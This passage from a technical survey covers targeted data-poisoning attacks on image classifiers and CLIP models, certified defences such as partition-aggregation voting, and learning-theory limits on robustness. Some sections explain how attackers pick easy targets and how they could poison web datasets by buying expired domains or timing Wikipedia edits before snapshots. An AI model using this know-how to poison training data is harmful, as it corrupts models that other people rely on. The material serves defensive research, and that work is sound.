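In a simple, direct experiment, a tester could take finished sets of 500 poisons, delete 50%, 75% or 90% of each at random, retrain, and compare the results with those for fresh sets made at the reduced sizes. The only extra work is making the fresh sets, and the comparison would show how far the rates in the table apply to filters. An attacker who expects a filter could likewise drop a random part of the set at each optimisation step while making the poisons.

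Defences that change the images or the training leave every poison in place, but they may fail on some targets for a similar reason. If blending or noise halves each poison's effect, the total effect is roughly that of half as many poisons, which may still be enough for an easy target. This is a conjecture, because weakening every poison may not be equivalent to removing half of them.

### How reliable the ranking is

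The comparison between the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores in a class of 1,000 test images leaves out the 900 in the middle. Xu and colleagues also drew 200 aeroplanes at random and calculated the correlation between EPA and attack success. For gradient matching the correlation was −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in success (the square of the correlation). With 200 images, that correlation is only just distinguishable from zero ($p\approx0.04$). For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511, so EPA accounted for about 26% of the variation.

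The weak correlation for gradient matching is consistent with the large gap between the extremes. At a rate of 1% the attack always succeeds on most pairs, so there is little variation to predict, and a correlation coefficient measures only the linear part of a relationship. In practice, though, EPA can identify a small group of unusually hard or easy aeroplanes but is of little use for assessing an ordinary one.

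On Tiny ImageNet, EPA failed to identify the targets that were easiest to attack. With gradient matching at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the targets with the lowest EPA were the hardest to capture for both poison classes tested. The attack succeeded on them 25% and 53% of the time, compared with 66% and 78% for the highest-EPA targets. With bullseye polytope, low-EPA targets were easier to capture for one poison class and harder for the other. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting, because with only 500 training images per class, networks never learn the classes well enough for their predictions to settle. The experiment was also small. The success rates are multiples of 1/32, which is consistent with four targets per group, and the EPA scores came from eight networks instead of 100. These results don't establish that EPA is useless on larger datasets, but there is no evidence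 yet that it works on them.

EPA is also difficult to use for defence because it requires the target's correct label, which a system in use does not have. Xu and colleagues therefore propose the dominant prediction score, the share of predictions that go to the most common label. For the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, the most common label was correct 99.55% of the time. For the fifth with the lowest scores, which should contain many of the easy targets, it was correct for only 911 of 2,000 images. The score also correlated even more weakly with attack success, at −0.095 for gradient matching, which is not significantly different from zero.

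The other difficulty is that both scores come from networks trained on clean data, which a researcher simulating attacks has but a defender who suspects poisoning does not. If the defender computes EPA from the suspect training set, successful poisons will change the target's score. That might help by making a captured target stand out as unstable, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

### The worst case for a defence

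Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should concentrate on the worst case, meaning the hardest targets. This makes sense for judging an attack, because an attack that succeeds only on images that were already close to being misclassified is not very impressive. For a defence, however, the worst case is the easiest target. In the dog experiment, a filter that left 50 poisons would appear to let 26% of attacks succeed if tested only on hard targets, and 66% if tested only on easy ones.

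They advise defenders to give priority to low-EPA samples, for instance by having people inspect them, checking whether several models disagree on them, or using defences with proven guarantees. Their experiments show which images need protection most, at least on CIFAR-10, but do not test whether any of these measures works.

A test of a defence could use the ranking with little extra work. Before running any attack, the tester would train clean networks, set aside the targets that those networks misclassify at the end of training, and divide the rest by EPA. Reporting the attack's remaining success rate separately for the lowest and highest groups would show whether the defence protects only targets that were already fairly safe. Twenty targets would be too few to divide, because zero successes in a group of ten is still compatible with a true success rate of 31%.

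The easy group deserves more weight when the attacker has more freedom to choose a target. A smuggler who has to get one particular bag past a scanner cannot choose an easy target, so the average over ordinary bags is a fair estimate of the risk. If any of a thousand bags will do, the smuggler can choose the one that clean models classify least reliably. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures let attackers find easy targets with less computation, although attackers could always find them by simulating attacks.

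### Predictions that depend on a few training images

As few as 50 altered images among 50,000 can decide a prediction. This is consistent with research on clean data, which has found that many predictions depend on a similarly small number of images. *Datamodels* (2022) measures this dependence by a test image's "data support", the smallest set of training images whose removal causes networks to misclassify that image on average.

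Trying every possible set is infeasible, so the method first builds a simple model of how training images affect a prediction. On CIFAR-10, it trains 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data, and records how strongly each network favours the correct label for a given test image. A linear regression then assigns each training image a weight for that test image. To estimate the data support, the researchers remove the images with the largest weights, retrain, and find how many removals it takes to change the prediction.

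Among 300 random test images, about half had an estimated data support (the smallest number of training images whose removal causes a misclassification) of 250 or fewer, over a quarter had less than 100, and a fifth had less than 40. These estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because retraining without the estimated set confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. No proof could certify such a prediction to a radius as large as its data support, because removing that many images does change the prediction.

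Mislabelling training images is more powerful than removing them. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, changing the labels of 35 chosen training images was enough to change the prediction. That is 0.07% of the training set, less than the lowest rate in the dog experiment. This suggests that when an attacker can change labels, a filter could fail to protect a target by missing only a few dozen poisons. A clean-label attacker, who can only make small pixel changes, would presumably need more images to achieve a similar effect.

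Some predictions depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training image $i$ on test image $t$ as the change in the probability of a correct prediction when $i$ is in the training set:

$$\text{infl}(i,t)=\Pr\big[\hat y(x_t)=y_t\mid i\text{ included}\big]-\Pr\big[\hat y(x_t)=y_t\mid i\text{ left out}\big].$$

Memorisation is the influence of a training image on a network's prediction for that same image. If networks trained on an image label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, its memorisation value is 0.8. To estimate memorisation values for CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on each image with those trained without it.

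Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended this strongly on only one memorised training image. When they removed all the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and those 888 images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

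Some of the pairs result from how people collected the dataset. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures of an unusual kind. In ImageNet, which has far more images, 1,462 test images (2.92%) had a strong link to training images, and 1,298 of those were linked to only one.

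*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), an earlier paper by Feldman, offers an explanation. Many datasets contain a few common kinds of image and a long tail of rare ones. If a network sees only one bird in an unusual pose, it must learn from that example to classify similar birds correctly. Ignoring isolated examples would therefore make it less accurate on rare images.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that a mislabelled or worthless image is statistically indistinguishable, during training, from a useful example of a rare kind. A defence that deletes isolated images may therefore remove the only training image that supports a correct prediction, and a training rule that limits the influence of each image weakens that support. Feldman and Zhang warn that such limits on memorisation disproportionately harm under-represented groups in the data. Overall accuracy reflects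 little of this damage, so tests of a defence should also measure accuracy on rare kinds of image.

Rare images may also be the easy targets. A typical aeroplane has hundreds of similar aeroplanes in the training data that help the model classify it correctly, but an unusual one has few, so poisons near it have less clean data to outweigh. This would explain why Xu and colleagues found low-EPA images so vulnerable, but nobody has yet shown that those images have a small data support. Measuring EPA and data support for the same targets would test the idea.

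The explanation probably does not apply to transfer learning. Feldman and Zhang repeated their measurements with the features fixed and only the last layer retrained. The number of training images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, so nearly all the memorisation took place in the earlier layers. Attacks on a frozen network rely instead on features the attacker knows in advance.

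## What can be proved about the prediction on a single sample

The success rates reported so far were measured with particular attacks, and a stronger attack could raise them. A certificate is a proof that no attack can change a model's prediction for one sample by altering up to a certain number of training images. That number is the certified radius. Unlike the limits on average error that Steinhardt and colleagues proved, a certificate applies to a single prediction.

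### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) gave what they believe to be the first such certificate against attackers who can add or remove any training images. The method has three steps.

1. Assign each training image to one of $k$ parts by a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
2. Train one network on each part.
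3. Let every network classify the target, and take the label with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

An added or removed image belongs to only one part. The other $k-1$ networks train on the same data as before and cast the same votes. At worst, the one affected network switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another label $c'$. The certified radius is then

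$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival label would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 networks classify the aeroplane photograph. "Aeroplane" gets 130 votes, "bird" gets 70, and the other 50 are spread across other classes. Thirty insertions or deletions could turn at most 30 votes from "aeroplane" to "bird", which would leave them tied at 100. "Aeroplane" would still win, because ties go to the class with the lower number and CIFAR-10 numbers aeroplanes 0 and birds 2. One more insertion or deletion could make the count 99 to 101, so the certified radius is 30. A photograph of a bird with the same lead over "aeroplane" would lose the tie, so its radius would be 29.

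Altering an image counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting a new version. The new version has a different pixel sum and may be assigned to a different part, so one altered image can change two votes. A radius of 30 therefore protects against only 15 altered images.

The proof fails if anything else connects the parts. If the defender assigned images to the parts in turn, in order of arrival, one extra image at the front would shift all the others and change every part, so the rule depends only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same network. The training code they started from rescaled pixel values using averages over the whole training set. One poison could have influenced all the networks through those averages, so they compute them separately for each part.

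The derivation assumes no perturbation bound, so the certificate covers mislabelled and visibly altered images as well as adaptive attacks. A defender can also compute it from data that may already contain poisons. If the vote on the suspect data has a radius of 30, and the suspect data differ from the clean data by at most 30 insertions or deletions, a vote on the clean data would have given the same label. The defender therefore needs only an upper limit on the number of poisons, not a clean copy of the data. The label may still be wrong. If networks trained on clean data would have misclassified the aeroplane, the certificate shows only that the poisons did not cause the error.

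### Why 250 parts cannot certify against 500 poisons

The lead in a vote among $k$ networks cannot exceed $k$, so the radius cannot exceed $k/2$. With 250 networks, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 125 insertions or deletions, or 62 altered images, since altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. The usual benchmark attack alters 500 images, so no vote among 250 networks can certify any prediction against it.

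A certificate for that attack would require at least 2,000 networks, each trained on about 25 images, that all agree. If the attacker adds the 500 poisons instead of altering existing images, 1,000 unanimous networks would be enough, each trained on about 50 images, or five per class. Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 such networks, which on average classified 23.2% of the test images correctly, so a unanimous vote for the correct label must be extremely rare.

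### Certified accuracy as a curve

Each test image has its own radius, so the results for a test set form a curve. For each number of changes, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose radius is at least that number. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy for zero changes and is zero for any number of changes above $k/2$.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives several points on the curve for CIFAR-10. The columns headed "refined" show results for finite aggregation, the paper's improved version of the method.

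| Insertions or deletions | 50 parts | 50 parts, refined | 250 parts | 250 parts, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

More parts allow larger leads in the vote but leave each network with less data. Going from 50 parts to 250 cuts each network's training set from about 1,000 images to about 200, and its accuracy from 56% to 35%. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but even the 70% for 50 parts is far below the 92% to 95% of the undefended networks in the earlier experiments. Those networks were ResNet-18s, while Wang and colleagues used an older architecture, so splitting the data does not explain the whole difference. The curves for 50 and 250 parts cross between 10 and 20 changes, so a defender has to guess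 the number of poisons before choosing between them.

Levine and Feizi summarise each curve by its median, the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. On CIFAR-10 the median is nine with 50 parts and five with 250. Nine changes correspond to four altered images, or 0.008% of the training set. With 1,000 parts there is no median, because accuracy is below 50% even without an attack. Easier tasks allow much larger radii. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the median is 448 changes with 1,200 parts, and ordinary accuracy is 95.9%.

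The term "certified accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. Levine and Feizi calculate it by letting the attacker use the whole budget separately on each test image. This is the relevant measure for targeted attacks, because the attacker has only one target. Wang and colleagues call it the certified fraction, and use "certified accuracy" for the lowest accuracy over the whole test set that a single poisoned training set could cause. Certified accuracy in their sense is always at least as high as the certified fraction, because poisons that flip one prediction may not flip another. With 50 parts and one change, it is 68.8%, while the certified fraction is 67.9%.

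### Finite aggregation

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes the worst about every network a poison reaches, namely that it voted for the winner before and votes for the runner-up afterwards. But some of those networks may have voted for the runner-up all along, in which case the poison gains nothing. Finite aggregation takes advantage of this. It cuts the data into $ks$ small pieces and trains $ks$ networks, each on $s$ pieces, so that every network still sees about $1/k$ of the data and every piece goes to $s$ networks. Write $v_c$ for the share of all votes that go to label $c$, and $v_{c|j}$ for its share among the $s$ networks that use piece $j$. Apart from a small correction for ties, the prediction cannot change from $c$ to $c'$ as long as

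$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{the }\rho\text{ largest}}\big(1+v_{c|j}-v_{c'|j}\big)\ \le\ v_c-v_{c'}.$$

The bracket measures how much harm a changed image in piece $j$ can do. It is 2, the value the original proof assumes for every poison, if all the networks using that piece voted for the winner, and 0 if they all voted for the runner-up. The sum assumes that the attacker picks the $\rho$ most damaging pieces.

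In the example with 130 votes to 70, the shares are 52% and 28%. If the networks using each piece divided in those same proportions, every bracket would be 1.24 instead of 2, and the radius would rise from 30 to 48. No larger radius is possible with these shares, because the brackets average 1.24 over all the pieces however the votes are distributed among them. The same averaging shows that the radius cannot exceed $k/2$, so finite aggregation with $k=250$ still cannot certify against 500 poisons.

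The measured gains are smaller. With $k=250$ and $s=16$, the radius grew for half of the test images, by about three changes on average. This required training 4,000 networks instead of 250, but accuracy did not fall. Other methods draw random subsets of the data instead of using fixed parts, and their certificates have a small probability of being wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, these methods certify less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons and less than 25% against 20, even with an allowed error rate of 0.1%. The original partition method certifies 46% against 10 poisons and 34% against 20, with no chance of error.

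### Exact certificates for changed labels

Certificates become much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. The defender can then trust all 50,000 images and learn features from them without using any labels. Each of the $k$ networks uses the labels in its own part only to train a last layer. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, at an accuracy of 89.0%. These certificates don't cover clean-label attacks such as gradient matching or bullseye polytope, which change images.

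Even for labels, the proof assumes that one change is enough to flip a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label changes in each network's part would move its vote to each wrong label. They then find the smallest total number of changes that would overturn the result. Suppose that every network in the example needs at least three changes. The attacker has to move 31 votes, which takes at least 93 label changes, so the radius is at least 92 instead of 30.

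Calculating how many changes a network needs is hard in general. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do it for infinitely wide networks, whose training has the same result as a much simpler method based on similarities between images. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and strong enough regularisation, the prediction for target $t$ is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(t,i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$ and $Q(t,i)$ is its similarity to the target, as the network's architecture defines it. Each image adds a fixed amount to the sum, and changing its label reverses that amount. The attacker's best strategy is to change the label with the largest contribution in favour of the current prediction, then the next largest, until the sign flips. Counting those steps gives the exact number of label changes required. With more than two classes the calculation is still exact for a single network,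 while for a vote it gives an upper and a lower limit that nearly coincide.

On CIFAR-10 with one choice of regularisation, this method certified a median of 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Even with a single network trained on all the data, it certified some images against 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the total. A vote among 1,000 networks cannot do that without such a calculation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether defenders need to split the data so finely, or at all. But the answer may depend on the network. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 with 1,000 parts is well above 219, even though they count all test images in the median and Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only the correctly classified ones. The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, the error shrinks as the layers get wider but does not disappear.

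### Bounding a whole training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies ordinary training without splitting the data. It computes a region that contains every set of weights training could reach under any of the changes the attacker is permitted to make. The attacker may be permitted to perturb the training data slightly, or to insert, remove or substitute whole samples. If every set of weights in the region gives the photograph the label "aeroplane", the prediction is certified. Such a method is sound, meaning that every certificate it issues is valid. It is also incomplete, because the region may include weights that no attack could produce, and one such set of weights can prevent a certificate.

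In the simplest version, each weight has a lower and an upper limit, and each training step updates both. The limits can drift apart quickly. Suppose a training step reduces a weight $w$ by a tenth, and $w$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The new weight lies between 0.81 and 0.99, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18. A method that treats the two occurrences of $w$ in $w-0.1w$ as unrelated gets a range of 0.79 to 1.01, which has a width of 0.22. After 50 such steps, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed one about 23. Sosnin and colleagues also use linear and mixed-integer programming to get tighter limits, which takes more computation.

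Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the limits from gradient-based bounding too loose for most purposes. They report that the limits become useless within a few training steps, particularly with more than two classes, and that researchers had tested the method only on small fully connected networks. No certificate of this kind yet covers a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

A method that is both sound and complete has to represent the training run exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) represents the attacker's changes, every training step and the final predictions as one system of equations with some whole-number variables, such as whether the attacker alters image $i$. A general-purpose solver then searches for stronger attacks while lowering a limit that no attack can exceed. When the strongest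 attack found reaches that limit, it is the worst possible attack, and the answer is exact.

All the tests train a tiny model, a single linear layer, on 80, 100 or 320 points. Training on the smallest set lasted 16 steps. On the set of 100 points, the solver found the provably worst attack within its one-hour time limit only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still gave a valid but inexact bound on the damage. Earlier incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets, where each poisoned point has more influence. The guarantee applies to only one choice of starting weights and data order. The tests measured damage to overall performance, but the equations can also represent an attack on a single target.

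### Why a missing certificate does not mean an attack exists

If a vote has a radius of 30, an attacker with 31 poisons succeeds only if each one lands in a different part whose network voted "aeroplane" and single-handedly changes that network's vote to "bird". Choosing the part is easy, because altering one colour value by 1 changes the pixel sum that determines the part. Changing a network's vote with one image out of 200 is harder. The proof also doesn't count the restrictions on a clean-label attacker in the defender's favour.

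A prediction can therefore have a certificate, a known attack that changes it, or neither. At a poisoning rate of 1%, most CIFAR-10 predictions have neither. The partition certificates don't extend to that rate, and the gradient matching results are for ordinary networks, not for a vote among 250 small ones. An attacker with 500 poisons could put two in each part, which is 1% of each network's data. To learn how well the vote resists poisoning, a tester would have to run the attack against it and measure residual success in the usual way.

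The mixed-integer method reports both the best attack found and the proven limit, which shows the range left undecided. For example, if the solver has found an attack that causes five errors and can prove only that none causes more than nine, the worst possible attack causes between five and nine. A paper on partition certificates could also report both numbers by attacking targets just beyond their certified radius.

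### Limits that apply to every learner

Beyond certificates for individual methods, researchers in learning theory study what the best possible method could guarantee against the same attacker. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. An adversary chooses a source of labelled samples, which supplies a training set and one target. The adversary sees both and can change up to a share $\eta$ (the poisoning rate) of the training set. The learner trains on the resulting set and then has to label the target correctly.

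The answer depends on how flexible the learner's family of classifiers is. The family's VC dimension, $d$, measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a single cut-off on a line and 3 for straight lines that divide a plane.

Chornomaz and colleagues credit earlier researchers with two results on this game. In 2021, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed that anything learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted poisoning if the poisoning rate goes to zero as the training set grows. In 2022, Hanneke and colleagues showed that in the realisable case, where some classifier in the family makes no mistakes, the lowest error any learner can guarantee at a fixed poisoning rate is $d\eta$ up to a constant factor.

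An example shows where the product $d\eta$ comes from. Suppose that $d$ unrelated points each make up a share $\eta$ of the data, and a single, easy point makes up the rest. When one of the $d$ points is the target, the attacker can overwrite nearly all of its training examples, and the learner has to guess. Together, the $d$ points make up a share $d\eta$ of possible targets, which is 1% when $d=10$ and the poisoning rate $\eta$ is 0.1%.

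In the agnostic case, the family need not contain a perfect classifier, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best one in it. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the extra error from poisoning is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. With the same numbers, this is 10 percentage points instead of 1. Collecting more data does not help if the poisoning rate stays the same, because every learner has some fixed source of data on which poisoning causes an extra error of this order at infinitely many training-set sizes.

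### Why the learner has to use randomness

Hanneke and colleagues also found that in the agnostic case a deterministic learner, one that always gives the same answer for the same data, can be wrong almost every time. In the simplest example there is only one point, and its label is a fair coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and has to predict one more, which nobody can do with better than 50% accuracy. Suppose the learner always predicts the more common side. The number of heads is rarely more than 100 away from 5,000, so an attacker who has seen the target toss and can alter 100 of the training tosses (1%) can give the wrong side the majority, and so make the learner wrong, about 98% of the time.

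A learner can avoid this by making its prediction depend gradually on the data. Suppose it predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. Altering 1% of the tosses now moves this probability by only five percentage points, so the error rises from 50% to about 55%. The gradual rule adds some error on slightly biased coins, at most 2.5 points in this example. A steeper slope gives the attacker more influence, but a gentler one adds more error on biased coins. The best compromise is for the probability to rise over a range of about $\sqrt\eta$ on either side of one half, which makes both the attacker's effect and the added error of order $\sqrt\eta$.

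No other rule does fundamentally better, because any learner that does well without poisoning must switch from predicting mostly tails to mostly heads within that same range. At some point in the switch, its prediction must be sensitive to small changes in the data. With $d$ coins, each appears in only $1/d$ of the training set. An attacker who makes all their changes to the target's coin can alter a fraction $d\eta$ of its tosses, so $\sqrt\eta$ becomes $\sqrt{d\eta}$.

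Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that the learner does not have to keep its random numbers secret. In the example, it could publish a random threshold between 0 and 1 in advance and predict heads when its calculated probability is above the threshold. The attacker would then know beforehand whether an attack would work, but the attack would work only if the threshold fell within the five-point band, which is just as likely as before.

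Levine and Feizi's vote is deterministic because they fix every seed. Their certificates remain valid, but when two labels are almost equally likely to be correct, the vote will also tend to be close, and the certified radius will be near zero.

These rates show how the risk grows with $d$ and $\eta$, but they are of little use for a particular photograph. Deep networks can fit almost any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so their $d$ is at least in the tens of thousands. At a poisoning rate of 1%, both $d\eta$ and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ are far above 1, so they guarantee nothing about an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. The formulas also assume the worst possible source of data, and real photographs are far from that worst case.

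### The lethal dose conjecture

A statement about individual targets has to account for how hard each one is to learn, and Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose one that does in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Let $n$ be the number of clean training samples the most data-efficient learner needs to predict the target correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that, when the training set has $N$ samples, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting and removing on the order of $N/n$ samples on average.

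For $N=50{,}000$, ignoring the unknown constant, a target that can be learned from 100 samples tolerates about 500 poisons. One that needs 1,000 samples tolerates about 50, and one that needs 5,000 tolerates about ten. With 500 poisons, a random selection of 100 samples contains one poison on average, and about 63% of such selections contain at least one, so a learner that needs 100 clean samples can no longer rely on getting them.

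Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in three settings. In the easiest, a perfect feature extractor sorts the images into $k$ groups, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. The learner needs on the order of $k$ samples to do this, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing on the order of $N/k$ of the $N$ training samples. With ten classes, that is comparable to the size of a whole class. In the hardest setting, the learner has to memorise the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. With 10,000 inputs in 50,000 samples, each input appears about five times, so changing a handful of samples is enough. In the remaining setting, each class forms a round cloud of points.

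A more general argument compares two possible worlds in which the target has different correct labels. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean samples. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of the $N$ training samples. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the learner needs at least about 100 clean samples, and the attacker needs to change about 500 samples out of 50,000. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it, since some pairs of worlds may take far more than $1/\delta$ samples to tell apart.

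If the conjecture is true, then voting among separately trained networks is close to the best possible defence. A defender who makes each part just large enough for the learner gets about $N/n$ parts, most networks vote correctly, and the radius is proportional to $N/n$. Any improvement must then come from the constant or from a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the data needed by giving each network better data augmentation, which doubled the certified robustness of the vote on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, without lowering accuracy. They also examined a nearest-neighbour defence that had appeared much more robust than the vote. When they turned its underlying method into a learner and let copies of that learner vote, the result was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

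The conjecture would also help explain why some targets are much harder to attack than others, since a photograph that networks learn to classify only from many examples should take fewer poisons to misclassify. It applies less well to attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the poisons for one test sample may not affect another, so adding up the danger to each sample overestimates the total damage a single poisoned training set can do.

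At a poisoning rate of 1%, the conjecture suggests that no defence can guarantee the label of a target that needs many more than 100 clean samples, if the attacker may insert and remove anything. A proof that took the clean-label restrictions into account could give a stronger guarantee. The defender could also reduce the number of samples a target needs. In Levine and Feizi's results for attacks that change only labels, networks trained from scratch on parts of the training set containing 50 images each were right 23% of the time, while those that started from features learned on all the images were right 76% of the time with the same number of labels. A feature extractor of that quality, trained on images the attacker could not tamper with, should give similar results when the attacker can change images as well as labels. The median radius would then be around 390 insertions or deletions,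 or 195 altered images, instead of four.

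## Evidence from image-text and language models trained on web data

Tests on CIFAR-10 assume that the attacker has already placed 500 poisons in the training set. This is much easier with web data, because developers collect millions or billions of files that nobody inspects individually. Defences are also much harder to test at this scale, since a single training run can take as much computation as a series of CIFAR-10 experiments.

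### What an attacker can get into a web dataset

Large image-text datasets are usually lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, it expires, and anyone who then buys it can put a new picture at an old address while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker could have bought domains for $60 in total and controlled 0.01% of the images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 408 million.

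To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted at least ten downloads a month for LAION-400M and at least 29 for Conceptual Captions, a smaller list of 3.3 million images. They did not serve any poisoned data themselves and found no sign that anyone else had used the method.

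Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could insert a false statement into an article just before it is copied. Even if moderators removed the statement within minutes, it would remain in the snapshot.

Defenders can block both routes without knowing the target. If the dataset's maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint of the file, users can reject any image that has changed since. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But a hash also changes when a website merely resizes a picture. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M differed noticeably from the originals, though none of the changes that Carlini and colleagues examined looked malicious. A strict check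 would therefore have discarded at least 45% of the dataset. It would also have accepted any image that was already poisoned when the maintainers recorded its hash. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo false edits.

### Changing the label of one image with false captions

The best-studied targets of such attacks are contrastive image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a batch of $B$ pairs with image embeddings $u_j$ and caption embeddings $v_j$, training minimises

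$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/T}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle u_k,v_j\rangle/T}}\right],$$

where $\langle u,v\rangle$ measures how similar two embeddings are and $T$ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The loss is low when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. To classify a photograph, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of an aeroplane" and picks the most similar one. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples.

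To make CLIP label an aeroplane photograph "bird", an attacker can add the photograph to the training data with captions about birds. The captions have to vary because, with only one, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards aeroplanes instead of moving the photograph's towards birds. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used captions from the training data that contained the name of the attacker's chosen class. They trained 32 models with several randomly chosen targets in each. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, 40% of attacks produced the intended label out of 1,000 possible labels.

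Someone who buys an expired domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions in the dataset, so Carlini and colleagues looked for images on purchasable domains whose captions already named the class they wanted the model to assign, such as "apple". For each of ten target photographs, they replaced 1,000 of these images with the target in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained one CLIP model on the altered dataset. The model assigned six of the ten targets to the intended class. The same training run included ten more sets of 1,000 poisoned images, each intended to make an image filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, and nine of these sets succeeded.

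The table lists the undefended results for single targets, including one from a test of a defence by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. (This is not the Yang who led the work on EPIC.)

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisons per target | Models trained | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 32, with several targets in each | 40% |
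| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 32, with several targets in each | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 million | 50 | 1, with 16 targets | 94% |
| Carlini and colleagues | about 400 million | 1,000 | 1, with 10 targets | 60% |

Carlini and Terzis, like Yang and colleagues, compare their tiny poisoning rates with the 1% typical of clean-label attacks on image classifiers, and conclude that contrastive models are far easier to poison. The comparison is unfair to contrastive models because the poisons here are copies of the target with false captions, and a few dozen wrong labels are often enough to change a prediction on CIFAR-10 too. Web data makes false captions practical because nobody checks the image-text pairs by hand. Automatic removal of duplicates is not much of an obstacle either, since Carlini and Terzis found that adding faint noise to the copies did not weaken the attack.

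### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

A defence against false captions has to break the link between an image and its caption. Purifying the images would not help, for the same reason that it does not help against mislabelled poisons.

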